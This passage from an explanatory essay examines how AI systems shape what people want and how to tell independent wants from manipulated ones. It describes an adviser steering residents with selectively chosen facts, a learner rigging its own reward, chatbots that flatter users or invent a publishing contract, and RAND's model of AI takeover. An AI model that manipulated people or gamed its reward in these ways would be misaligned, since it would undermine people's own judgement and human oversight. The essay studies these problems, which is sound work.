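It is also hard to say what would happen if an AI did nothing. Harms pointed out that its owners would probably switch it off and build another. If the replacement would have changed people's values over the years, the first AI has a reason to make the same changes.

His answer was to make the pause very short. He supposes that in any given minute the AI has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of freezing until the minute is over. The baseline is what people would want if it had frozen just now. This lets the AI help the residents defend themselves, since their defences would survive a minute's pause.

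Slow manipulation also passes this test. Suppose a resident talks to the adviser for 20 hours over several weeks, and each minute makes him 0.05 percentage points more likely to want the reservoir. Over the 1,200 minutes, that adds up to 60 points. Yet comparing each minute with a minute of silence gives a similarity of 0.9995 every time, so the average is also 0.9995. The test permits almost any change that is gradual enough if the pause is short, but forbids good teaching if the pause is long. Harms himself called his penalty obviously inadequate.

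Perhaps an AI's influence should be compared with something other than silence. Another reader suggested that each instruction should permit an ordinary amount of influence, so a request to learn philosophy would allow about as much change as philosophy lessons usually cause. Kanwal and Tran similarly propose limiting how far an AI shifts people's preferences relative to a reference, which in some settings might be a human tutor. Harms liked the reader's idea but worried that a propagandist could pay the AI to use its permitted influence to promote his cause.

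For the town, the baseline might be what residents would want if a hired engineer had answered the same questions. This is probably the most usable version, because it lets people learn things and would still detect an adviser that cuts support for the wetland from 90 per cent to 7. But we would have to decide what a good engineer ought to say, which is a judgement about advice and not a measure of what the residents would otherwise have wanted.

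### What counts as ordinary change?

People's wants change even without AI, as they grow older, read and talk to one another. Carroll and colleagues tried to include such changes in their 2022 simulation of recommenders. Ideally, they would have measured how a person's tastes develop when she can see and take in every available item, instead of choosing from a short, biased list. Because nobody can do this, they used a recommender that picks items at random, and they called the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*.

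They then trained a long-sighted recommender to do well by three standards at once: users' tastes at the time, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed naturally. The table compares it with one trained only on engagement.

| Tastes used to judge the recommendations | Trained on engagement only | Trained on all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Tastes at the time | 7.49 | 5.28 |
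| Original tastes | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Natural tastes | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The second recommender got about 30 per cent less engagement but did far better by the other two standards. A company couldn't look up its users' natural tastes as the researchers could in a simulation, so the researchers also tried predicting those tastes from records of past choices. A recommender trained on those predictions did almost as well.

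A random recommender also influences what people want. If two-thirds of a music catalogue is dance music, about two-thirds of the songs it picks for Tom will be dance music, and his "natural" tastes will partly reflect what the catalogue contains.

In the town, natural change is whatever would happen as residents talk to neighbours, read the local paper and walk in the valley. If a neighbour's photographs of herons would have persuaded them to want the wetland, the adviser may serve that new want. The adviser breaks the rule only if it leads them to want something else.

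The rule fails when the influence is already part of ordinary life. Suppose the residents use two advisers, from different companies, that both steer them towards the reservoir. Either one is enough to win over 93 per cent of the towns that first leaned towards the wetland. Removing just one leaves that figure the same, so by this measure neither has changed anything. Yet with both gone, only 10 per cent of those towns would want the reservoir. As the neighbours and the newspaper editor start using AI too, more of its influence becomes part of ordinary conditions, and the rule fails to count it.

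If we instead removed all AI from the baseline, jobs, schools and medicine would be different too, and nobody can say what the residents would want in that world. It might be a poor guide anyway, since it could still contain the developer and his false claims. Carroll and colleagues (2024) find an inactive baseline useful for theory but accept that it is hard to pin down in practice. They say designers should be more cautious about influence where the baseline is especially hard to specify.

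### Affecting wants without aiming at them

Another approach is to examine how the AI chooses its actions, rather than what people end up wanting. The AI may affect what people want, but it must not choose an action because of that effect.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, turn this into a training method. They call a part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate action can easily harm it. People's preferences and political beliefs are examples.

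They illustrate the method with a robot that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but someone is blocking the path, which runs beside a river. A robot with ordinary training pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. A *path-specific objective* scores each action as though the person would stay on the path whatever the robot did. Pushing the person therefore adds nothing to the score, because the short way still counts as blocked, so the robot goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, though, the robot takes the short way.

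An adviser's influence on residents works the same way:

answers → wants → approval

Suppose a company scores the adviser by how many residents approve of the final plan. Given residents' current preferences, the best plan would please 60 per cent of them. The adviser could get 95 per cent to approve of the dam by talking it up, so ordinary training rewards it for doing so. Under a path-specific objective, the company first predicts what residents would have wanted by default and then scores each answer as though they still wanted it, so talking up the dam no longer raises the adviser's score.

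The company still needs a baseline for what residents would want by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating how their wants would develop under some trusted way of behaving, using a rule of thumb for how wants usually develop, or assuming they stay as they are. A mistaken baseline does less harm here than in Harms's formula. The company will score answers by the wrong wants, but as long as the baseline doesn't depend on what the adviser does, the adviser still gains nothing by changing what residents want. In particular, it has no reason to pull their wants back toward the baseline. An adviser with this objective could also expose the developer's false claims without losing anything.

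The method can't prevent unintended harm. Farquhar and colleagues tried it on the toy news recommender that Krueger's team had built. All three kinds of baseline slowed the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy, but none stopped it. The simulated readers became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations caused some drift. Accurate recommendations caused more because they showed readers the same topics more often.

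The researchers conclude that removing the motive is enough only if the delicate thing is *stable*, meaning that actions with other aims are unlikely to damage it. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since people hear from many sides. But they also imagine a user whose present views make the most interesting articles the ones that would radicalise her. A recommender designed only to show her interesting articles would radicalise her even though that was not its purpose.

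An adviser that favours dams only because of some old training text has no aim, so it fully satisfies the rule. Yet its bias could affect the vote as much as a lobbyist's would, and it would then be odd to call the residents' wants independent. The rule is better understood as a standard of conduct for AI systems. It is valuable because a system with no reason to change people's wants also has no reason to look for a way round each new safeguard. Companies should adopt it before they see signs of trouble. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that a system that can hardly influence people has little incentive to try, so the incentive may appear only once the system becomes more persuasive.

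Byrnes's objection to AI that doesn't care what people end up wanting applies here too. Suppose the hydrologist sees that the residents have misread her survey, and redraws the diagram until they understand it. She is trying to change what they believe, and she knows this will change what they want. If a path-specific objective treats beliefs as delicate, an AI in her place gains nothing by redrawing the diagram. If the objective protects only what people ultimately care about, the AI is free to try to change their beliefs, and can then select true facts that lead them to favor the dam.

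An adviser's effort to be understood doesn't show that the advice is good, either. One of Byrnes's readers remarked that a sincere conspiracy theorist tries just as hard to be understood. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision, and most of what matters here seems to depend on that choice.

### Asking people without steering the answer

An AI that learns what people want while it works can also cheat by influencing what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child, representing the AI, who will adopt whichever career a parent recommends as its goal. The child scores 10 for becoming a banker if that is its goal, but only 1 for becoming a doctor if that is its goal. Its mother will recommend banking and its father medicine. A child that wants a high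 score will ask its mother, and so choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process *riggable*. If asking the mother loses the child a point, the child still asks her because it gets 9 points instead of 1, even though losing the point leaves it worse off by the standards of either career. In one of their experiments, where both parents would say "doctor", a trained child asked neither, remained formally undecided, and pursued the banker's money.

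A process is *unriggable* if nothing the learner does can shift the answer on average, but the learner can still exploit such a process. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can change the rule so that it earns the point if the other side wins. The process is still unriggable, because the AI is as likely to be rewarded for a white win as for a black one. But the AI can now earn the point by losing on purpose, which is much easier than winning.

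The researchers therefore prefer a process that is *uninfluenceable*, where the right goal depends only on facts that the learner cannot change:

*P*(goal | evidence) = Σ *P*(goal | world) × *P*(world | evidence).

The sum runs over all the ways the world might be. The learner can use evidence to find out which world it is in, but each world already fixes how likely each goal is to be the right one. For example, if the parents are sure to agree, it doesn't matter which of them the child asks.

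A system that had to find out what the town wanted could rig the answer by holding its meeting at the anglers' club or at the bird reserve. Armstrong and colleagues explain a general remedy using the example of a goal written on paper in an envelope. If we tell an AI to pursue the goal put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect that goal. If we tell it to pursue whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, it can write the goal itself. The remedy is to tell it to pursue what the envelope would have contained an hour from now if we had never switched it on. The AI can still change what's in the envelope, but that won't change its goal.

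The remedy can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but it does so by bringing back the inactive AI. Anything residents come to want because of a conversation with the system doesn't count, however good the conversation was. The remedy also takes some control away from people. Armstrong and colleagues say that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so the town would have to settle nearly everything in advance. If the system then told residents something that changed their minds, they couldn't make it act on their new preferences. Residents who had never thought about the valley would have nothing to put in the envelope.

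### Who is left to compare with?

Researchers estimate what people would otherwise have wanted by finding similar people whom the system hasn't reached. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults. Some discussed personal problems with one of three versions of an AI over three weeks, while others only filled in surveys. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also had a control group. It followed up with participants four weeks after its 21-day trial, when 133 of the original 183 were still responding.

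Other experiments have no comparison group without AI. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a month-long trial with OpenAI in which researchers assigned people to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations, all with an AI. Comparing these groups can show whether one kind of use changes preferences more than another, but not what anyone would have preferred without AI.

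Influence can also reach people second-hand. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a healthcare experiment that could detect this. Researchers randomly chose 117 of 179 physicians and gave a chatbot to about half of those physicians' patients, also at random. The remaining 62 physicians saw no patients with the chatbot. If patients without the chatbot fared differently depending on whether their physician also saw patients who had it, the physicians had probably been influenced by those patients. The same design would work for an AI adviser given to some households in some towns and to no households in others.

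People who don't use the AI being studied still use other AI. In Velez and colleagues' trial of a covert chatbot, the control group rated how often they used AI at 3.29 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. *Tailored to you* checked whether its participants' use of other chatbots had distorted the results, and found that it made little difference. This supports the study's comparison between its own versions of a chatbot, but it doesn't show what people who used no chatbot would have wanted.

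Suppose a system moves people's wants by 10 points, and a share *q* of the comparison group uses a system elsewhere that has the same effect. A trial will show a difference of 10 × (1 − *q*) points, which is 8 points if a fifth of the group does so and 1 point if nine-tenths do. To detect an effect a tenth as large, researchers need about a hundred times as many people. Once everyone uses such a system, the trial will show no difference, just as it would if the system had no effect. Using the few people who still avoid AI as the comparison group won't help much, because whatever makes them avoid it probably also affects what they want.

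Companies could prepare to measure this by recording what people want before launching a system and by delaying the launch in places chosen at random. The comparison between places works only while the delay lasts, and only if people in the delayed places aren't already using something similar.

A longer-lasting method is to vary the system's aim instead of people's access to it. Salvi and colleagues did this by marking a random fifth of a book catalogue as sponsored. A company could likewise give some towns an adviser that favours green bus shelters and others an adviser that favours blue ones, so that no town has to go without AI, and then measure how far residents come to want the colour their adviser favours. This would replace the invented example's 0.90 with a measured figure, at least for bus shelters, although it would miss any bias that all the advisers shared.

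## Can independence be judged by how a person came to hold a want?

Comparing people with a baseline requires someone to say what they would have wanted without the AI. We could instead look at how a person came to want something and what she thought about it along the way. Philosophers have proposed several rules of this kind, and we can test them on three residents of the town.

Martin wanted the reservoir because he believed a wetland would bring malaria to the valley. The adviser showed him health records from towns beside similar wetlands. None of those towns has malaria, and he now wants the wetland. Joan shows her poems to a chatbot, which praises every one. After a year, she has left her writing group and wants the chatbot's opinion more than anyone else's. Hana has had an AI tutor since she was five. It taught her to read and to argue, and it always spoke warmly of medicine. She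 is now twenty and wants to be a doctor.

Most people would probably say that Martin's new want is his own and feel uneasy about Joan's. Hana's case is harder to judge, because we would hardly think about it if her mother had done what the tutor did.

Joan's story has a real counterpart. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a security guard in Guangdong who worked twelve-hour shifts and wrote poetry in his spare time. A chatbot praised his poems for months, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where in his town to meet an agent and sign it. The chatbot had invented all of this. The guard printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the chatbot company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation.

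### Would she have resisted?

Christman (1991), in *Liberalism and Individual Positive Freedom*, judges a desire by its history. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if it meets four conditions:

- She was in a position to reflect on how the desire developed.
- She did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
- Her lack of resistance did not come from something that inhibits self-reflection, such as drugs or emotional stress, unless she had chosen with a clear head to expose herself to it.
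- Her reflection and the resulting desires are minimally rational, which means that they contain no obvious inconsistency.

The rule concerns how a desire arose, whatever the desire is for. A woman might hate the idea of loving a particular man until she falls in love with him. For Christman, her autonomy depends on what she thinks of the way she fell in love. She can be autonomous even if her beliefs are false. Christman worried that if autonomy required good evidence, a better-informed choice would always be a freer one, and it would be hard to say at what point a choice becomes unfree.

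Martin passes this test easily, since he watched his own mind change and did not object. But he would also have passed before he met the adviser, as long as he had picked up his mistaken idea about malaria in a way he would accept. By this test, the adviser made him better informed but no more autonomous. That seems right, because people can be wrong about mosquitoes and still control what happens in their valley.

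Whether Joan's want passes the test depends on what she knows about the chatbot. In the experiments on sycophancy, people often described a flattering chatbot as objective. If Joan would have stopped caring about its opinion on learning that it praises everyone's poems, her want fails. It passes if she has known this all along and enjoys the praise, unless loneliness has impaired her judgement enough to count as inhibiting reflection.

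The phrase "would not have resisted" doesn't specify which version of the person would do the resisting. Sally, the kind woman to whom psychologists gave a killer's values overnight, would have fought them if she had known what they were doing, but the next morning she might have thanked them. The natural reading is that the earlier Sally decides, which gives the right answer. But when an adviser shifts a resident's wants slightly with every minute of conversation, there is no clear "before", because he is always almost the same person he will be a minute later. And Hana had no earlier self to consult, since at five she had no views about careers or education.

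Christman wrote the rule for adults whose childhoods were not manipulative, an assumption he called "highly artificial". He thought people could still judge their upbringing by looking back on it. Parts of a woman's character are not autonomous if she would not have wanted her parents and teachers to form them the way they did, or if her conditioning has left her unable to think clearly about it.

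Hana looks back and is grateful. Her tutor taught her to think clearly, but also taught her what a good education is. If she learned from the tutor that the best education gives a child a vocation early, she will naturally approve of her own. The main objection to the historical test is that someone who shapes a person thoroughly enough also shapes how that person later judges the shaping. Plenty of parents have done the same, so the objection doesn't prove that Hana's want isn't hers, but it does make her gratitude weak evidence that it is.

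One of Christman's own examples suggests a better check, which doesn't depend on what Hana now thinks of the tutor. A woman grows up in a culture that teaches her to be subservient, then moves to one full of opportunities, and stays with an abusive husband who tells her she may leave whenever she likes. Christman considers her unfree because her upbringing never let her weigh her values against reasonable alternatives. We could check whether Hana's upbringing let her do this by finding out whether the tutor ever introduced her to people who had chosen differently, or to anyone who thought the tutor was wrong about medicine.

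### Does she decide in her own way, and for reasons?

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of moral responsibility based on how a person makes decisions. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, distinguishes the ability to do otherwise from *guidance control*, which he thinks is enough for responsibility. A person has guidance control of an action when it comes from her own way of deciding, which must be moderately responsive to reasons. Roughly, this means she would recognise a sensible pattern of reasons for acting differently and could act on such reasons.

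A person makes a way of deciding her own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. She comes to see, based on the evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for them. Fischer is willing to drop the requirement about praise and blame in response to Mele's example of Phil, a man who becomes convinced that nobody deserves either but still seems as responsible as anyone else.

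Martin could hardly do better on this test. He changed his mind because of the health records, and would have stuck with the reservoir if they had shown malaria.

Joan's case resembles another of Mele's examples, in which an agoraphobic man called Fred hasn't left his house for ten years but would leave if it were on fire. On the original theory, that makes Fred responsive enough to reasons to be responsible for staying in. Joan would presumably put down her phone in a fire, so she is responsive enough too. Fischer says he could accept a stricter version, in which responding only to extreme reasons isn't enough, but he doesn't say how strict it should be. In Joan's case, the obvious test is whether she responds to reasons for doubting the chatbot, such as a friend showing her that it also praised a shopping list.

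It is also unclear what counts as Joan's way of deciding. Suppose she now settles most questions by asking the chatbot and doing what it suggests. Her way of deciding may respond to reasons very well, perhaps better than she used to by herself, if we count the chatbot as part of it, but hardly at all if we count only her own contribution. Fischer acknowledges a general puzzle about how to tell one way of deciding from another, and it becomes a practical problem when assistants do much of the deciding.

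Hana easily passes, since she weighs reasons well and sees herself as responsible for what she does. Fischer's view of Professor Plum supports the same conclusion. According to Pereboom, Fischer holds that Plum isn't responsible when neuroscientists manipulate him directly, because the way of deciding they produce isn't his own, but can be responsible if they designed him that way from the start of his life. A tutor that begins at five is closer to the second case. Fischer can reply that the scientists override a way of deciding that a grown man already has, while a baby doesn't have one yet. This explains why the button is worse, but it doesn't explain as well why the early design is acceptable. A company that wanted loyal customers might conclude that it should start with children.

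Even for adults, the test covers only part of what an AI system can change. A system can alter which considerations a person treats as reasons, and how much weight she gives them, without making her less responsive to reasons. If the adviser gets residents to care less about their bills and more about herons, they will still reason well but from different priorities.

### Was the influence hidden?

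On other accounts, which focus on whoever is doing the influencing, a want is independent if it didn't come from manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware by trying to understand what was affecting their decision. Persuasion and coercion are open by comparison. In a case of coercion such as a robbery, the victim knows why she is handing over her purse.

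Deception is only one kind of manipulation on this view. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria plausibly manipulates its customers by putting the healthy food at eye level, though it may be justified. Nutrition labels are acceptable because they help people think.

Nobody manipulated Martin, who saw the records and knew what they were for. Joan can see the praise, but she can't easily see that everyone gets it. But the definition of manipulation requires intent, so if the praise is an unintended by-product of training on users' ratings, nobody has manipulated her. If Hana's parents chose the tutor because it was enthusiastic about medicine, and told her so, then nothing was hidden from her either.

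Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that manipulation is often open. In an example from Anne Barnhill, a father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels so guilty that she cancels her trip. She may know exactly what he is doing. In another example, a specialist in online advertising turns thirty and starts seeing ads for baby products. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore the ads, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

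If manipulation has to be hidden, it stops being manipulation once the victim notices it. Klenk objects that this view makes victims partly responsible for preventing manipulation, and would tempt governments to educate the public when they should restrain the manipulators. The experiment with sponsored books supports his objection, because telling readers about the promotion made no clear difference to what they chose.

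### Did the influencer care about her reasons?

Klenk proposes that a manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something, and chooses a method without regard to whether it shows them any reasons they have for doing so. He first called this careless influence. In *Rethinking Manipulation* (2024) he prefers "indifference", since a manipulator may plan very carefully. Whether influence is manipulative depends on why the influencer chose that method. The account can apply to software that has no intentions. A video site's recommender functions to keep people watching, and it doesn't choose the next video in order to show anyone a reason to watch it.

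This account gives the clearest answer about Joan. The chatbot praises her poems because praise earned good ratings in training, and it would have praised any other poems too, so its influence is manipulative whether or not anyone meant it to be.

The more surprising answer is that the adviser would have manipulated Martin if the company had trained it purely to win votes for the wetland and it used the health records because facts persuade people best. This holds even though the records were real and gave him an excellent reason to change his mind. Klenk accepts this sort of result, and also sees a politician as manipulative if she offers voters rational arguments only because they are the best way to win the election.

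This is a sensible judgment of the adviser, which might have used forged records if they had worked better, but we learn little about Martin from it. Klenk says that his definition covers acting manipulatively and does not say what it is to be manipulated. A person can therefore get a well-founded want from a manipulative adviser, and we would need another test to tell whether the want is his own. Like the rule that an AI must not aim at what people end up wanting, the definition works better as a standard of conduct.

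When Hana was five, the tutor rewarded her with stickers. By Klenk's definition that was manipulation, as is much of what parents do with children too young to understand reasons, and he suspects that such manipulation is often permissible. By the time she was fifteen, the tutor was explaining what doctors do and why it matters. If it chose its explanations to show her reasons, it wasn't manipulating her, even if nobody explained why a person might prefer to be a carpenter. By then she cared deeply about illness, largely because of the tutor, so the reasons it showed her really were reasons for her.

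Klenk admits that the account needs more work on what it means to reveal reasons, and that it might classify too much generative AI as manipulative. A language model gives the replies that its training rewarded, and it is hard to say when a concern for reasons explains a reply. He suggests comparing the method the influencer chose with the one it would have chosen if its aim had been to reveal reasons.

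The table shows how the four tests treat the three residents.

| Test | Martin, argued out of a false belief | Joan, flattered into dependence | Hana, taught by an AI from childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christman: would the person have resisted? | Passes | Fails if knowing how the chatbot praises people would have put her off | Passes if she approves on looking back with a clear head |
| Fischer and Ravizza: her own way of deciding, responsive to reasons | Passes | Passes the original version, doubtful on a stricter one | Passes |
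| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Passes | Fails only if somebody intended the flattery | Passes |
| Klenk: indifference to reasons | Depends on why the adviser used the records | Fails | Fails for the early years, passes later if the tutor set out to show her reasons |

### What the law forbids

Legislators have had to choose their own tests. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A companion ban covers systems that exploit people's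 age, disability or social or economic situation.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) give its non-binding interpretation of these bans. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that, under the guidelines, the bans can apply even if nobody intended to deceive. The guidelines permit "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to both reason and emotion as long as it explains the system's objectives and how the system works. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the guidelines also describe personalised advertising as "not inherently manipulative".

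Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the ban as aimed at manipulation that people don't notice. That makes the ban closest to the hidden-influence test, though it doesn't require intent and adds a baseline and a threshold of harm. An adviser that disclosed its preference for the dam and argued for it would probably be persuading people lawfully. One that concealed its preference might impair residents' ability to make an informed decision, but the ban also requires significant harm, which would be hard to show if most of them had come to love the dam. Joan's chatbot might break the law if her dependence harmed her badly enough. Hana's tutor would almost certainly be legal.

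In *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, Radel-Cormann (2026) describes new bans that the EU added to Article 5. They cover AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent or sexual material involving children, and they apply from 2 December 2026. She mentions no change to the rules on manipulation.

American laws on companion chatbots focus on making sure people know they are talking to a machine. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a companion service to tell users this at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice whenever a reasonable person might mistake the chatbot for a human, and regular reminders for users the company knows are children. Both laws also require companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

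The notices apply a weak version of the hidden-influence test, because they disclose that a person is talking to software but not how the software affects her. Joan has always known that her chatbot is software, and the experiments on sycophancy suggest that knowing this does little to reduce the effect of flattery. An early version of the Californian bill would have helped Joan more, because it required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that requirement.

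China's internet regulator went further in its December 2025 draft rules for humanlike AI services. The draft barred companies from designing products with the goal of replacing users' social contacts, controlling their minds or making them addicted. It also required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave. These rules address Joan's dependence itself and apply even if she knows about the flattery and likes it. They are somewhat like Klenk's test because they focus on what a company designed its product to do. But if a chatbot was trained only on ratings, its maker could say that dependence was never a goal.

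### What companies tell their models

AI companies also write rules for their own systems. These can go beyond the law because a company doesn't have to prove harm in court before changing its model. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, tells them not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda of their own, and counts selective emphasis as a way of steering. That would cover an adviser that picks true facts to get a dam built. It also tells models not to flatter users, which would cover Joan's chatbot. Like Klenk's test, the ban on agendas looks at why the model says what it says. It wouldn't cover a bias towards dams that the model had learned from old training text, because the model would have no agenda.

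Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, draws on several of the tests. Claude may influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion or self-interest that are accurate and relevant. It should treat reluctance to disclose how it is influencing someone as a warning sign, which is a version of the hidden-influence test. It may let people rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, which is close to Christman's test. Joan's dependence would meet that last standard only if she would approve of it on reflection, but she might approve because she is dependent.

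Such documents state what a company wants, and models don't always comply, as when Claude confirmed users' suspicions about stalkers.

A tutor like Hana's could follow all of these rules. It could remind her that it is an AI, say openly that it hopes she will study medicine, give her honest reasons, encourage her to see her friends, and earn her sincere approval when she is twenty. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, warns that people who routinely rely on persuasive systems may lose some of their ability to judge independently, even when the systems serve a good purpose. The rules wouldn't require anyone to check whether this had happened to Hana, or whether she had ever learned from anyone who disagreed with her tutor.

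## What changes when the same AI systems shape a whole society's wants?

Suppose Hana's tutor taught every child in her country and spoke warmly of medicine to all of them. Most would still choose something else, and any child who chose medicine might have done so anyway, so someone who examined a single child's choice would probably find nothing wrong. But if the tutor raised the share who wanted to be doctors from 2 per cent to 4, the country would have twice as many applicants to medical school without anyone having decided that it should.

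### A slight push in one direction

Suppose a region of a million voters holds a referendum on a reservoir, and without AI the reservoir would lose by 496,000 votes to 504,000. Everyone consults the same AI adviser, whose answers slightly favour the reservoir, and one voter in a hundred switches from opposing it to supporting it. The reservoir now wins by 506,000 votes to 494,000, although 99 per cent of people voted as they would have without the adviser.

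If those 10,000 voters had changed their minds after talking to friends who were as likely to push one way as the other, most of the changes would have cancelled out. The net effect would typically have been about 100 votes, and the reservoir would still have lost. So the adviser matters because it pushes everybody in the same direction, even if it affects each person no more than a friend does. The covert chatbot's effect was also about one percentage point, which researchers couldn't tell apart from zero.

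Such a push changes the result more often when votes are usually close. Suppose the adviser adds one percentage point to support for the dam when it aims at the dam, and subtracts one when it aims at the wetland. If support across many regions averages 50 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 points, switching the adviser's aim changes the result in about 8 per cent of regions. If the standard deviation is only 2 points, the figure is about 38 per cent. A system can therefore take a good deal of control from the electorate while leaving each person almost complete control over her own vote.

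### How many opinions are there?

Shared influence also reduces how much we can learn from a vote. Suppose a million people vote on whether the rock under a valley will hold water, and each has a 51 per cent chance of being right. If they judge independently, the majority is almost certain to be right, because their errors cancel. If they all make the same errors, the majority is no more likely to be right than a single voter.

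Let *n* be the number of voters and *r* the correlation between any two people's opinions. (Strictly, *r* is the correlation between their errors, since people who agree because they are all right lose nothing.) If each opinion has variance σ², the average of all *n* has variance

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*.

The average of *m* independent opinions has variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

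*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a million voters and *r* = 0.01, the effective number of voters is 1,000,000 / 10,001, or about 100. The majority's chance of being right about the rock drops from near certainty to roughly 58 per cent. A hundred million voters with the same correlation would also count as about 100, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*.

This formula describes the information in votes, not who controls the result. If the adviser's tilt were equally likely to add or remove one point, *r* would be about 0.0004, which leaves about 2,500 independent opinions. That is plenty for judging most questions, but the same tilt was enough to decide the referendum. If everybody listens to one honest hydrologist, their opinions become highly correlated, but they may vote better than they would without her.

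### Who could still decide?

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), of the American research organisation RAND, take a different approach to collective control in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. They start from social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is *decisive* if the group adopts whatever all the coalition's members favour, regardless of what others want. A decisive coalition is *minimal* if losing any member would make it no longer decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

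On a town council of five people that decides by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition. There are ten such trios, all human. Moon and Boudreaux describe three ways in which AI could erode this arrangement:

- **Human disenfranchisement:** the council automates some of its work and drops two members, so that two people can now decide for everybody.
- **AI enfranchisement:** two of the five seats go to AI systems. There are still ten decisive trios, but only one is entirely human.
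- **AI agenda control:** five people still vote, but an AI system chooses which projects reach them.

The model ends with a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux explains why AI systems in that position would be hard to remove. The systems would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing the systems from so many institutions would be costly.

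None of the three routes involves changing what people want. If the adviser persuades residents to love the dam, any majority of them can still decide whether it is built, so none of the three measures changes. Like the counterfactual account, the model tests the link from wants to outcomes, but it also measures how many people share in that link. Agenda control comes closest to shaping wants, since residents who never hear of a wetland are unlikely to start wanting one, but in the model it is a limit on their options.

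Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override an AI system's recommendations. A falling rate is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the recommendations have improved, that people have stopped checking them, or that people have come to want what the system recommends. His own habit of writing down his ideas before he asks a model anything may be more useful. He does this because he worries that he'll accept whatever it gives him.

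### When culture does the shaping

People get most of their wants from the culture around them rather than from advice about particular decisions. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) summarises that paper's argument about culture: a flood of AI-generated content would change how culture evolves, and some of it might exploit human weaknesses.

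Kulveit develops this idea in a later essay, *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. In 1856 a young Xhosa woman in southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. They killed about 400,000 cattle, and about 40,000 people starved. The belief died out with the communities it had ruined. Until now, every idea has needed human brains to spread, which has limited how much harm a lasting idea can do to the people who hold it. If AI systems increasingly write, select and repeat ideas for one another, an idea could keep spreading no matter how badly its human believers were doing.

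A harmless version of this has already happened. In 2024, Google's AI suggested adding glue to pizza sauce, based on an old joke on Reddit. A journalist tried it and wrote about it, and AI systems soon cited the article in support of the recipe.

Kulveit concludes that money and votes don't protect people once something else has taken over their preferences, since the Xhosa would have voted to kill the cattle. This is self-ratifying control on the scale of a society. Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, adds that cultural disempowerment is hard to notice because people judge their culture by preferences it gave them. Sahoo would therefore measure how much of a society's culture people make and select themselves, and how much of it they discuss with each other rather than with AI. These measures have the advantage of not depending on whether people are content, but they track what happens to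 people's wants only indirectly, since a human songwriter can manipulate listeners too.

The main objection is that people would still be the customers. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that as long as people have much more money than AI systems, human demand will determine which culture succeeds. AI might exploit some people, but others would see them doing badly and copy those who were flourishing. Kulveit replied that this treats consumers' preferences as given, when culture largely sets them. He pointed out that people in India and Pakistan who have very little money influence right-wing debate in America through anonymous accounts.

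Copying people who flourish protects against some harms, because anyone can see that a man who no longer eats or sleeps properly is a bad model. It works less well for the valley, because whether the town with the dam or the town with the herons is flourishing depends on what you already care about. The reply that people will own the AI systems that produce culture doesn't help most of us either, since there may be only a few owners.

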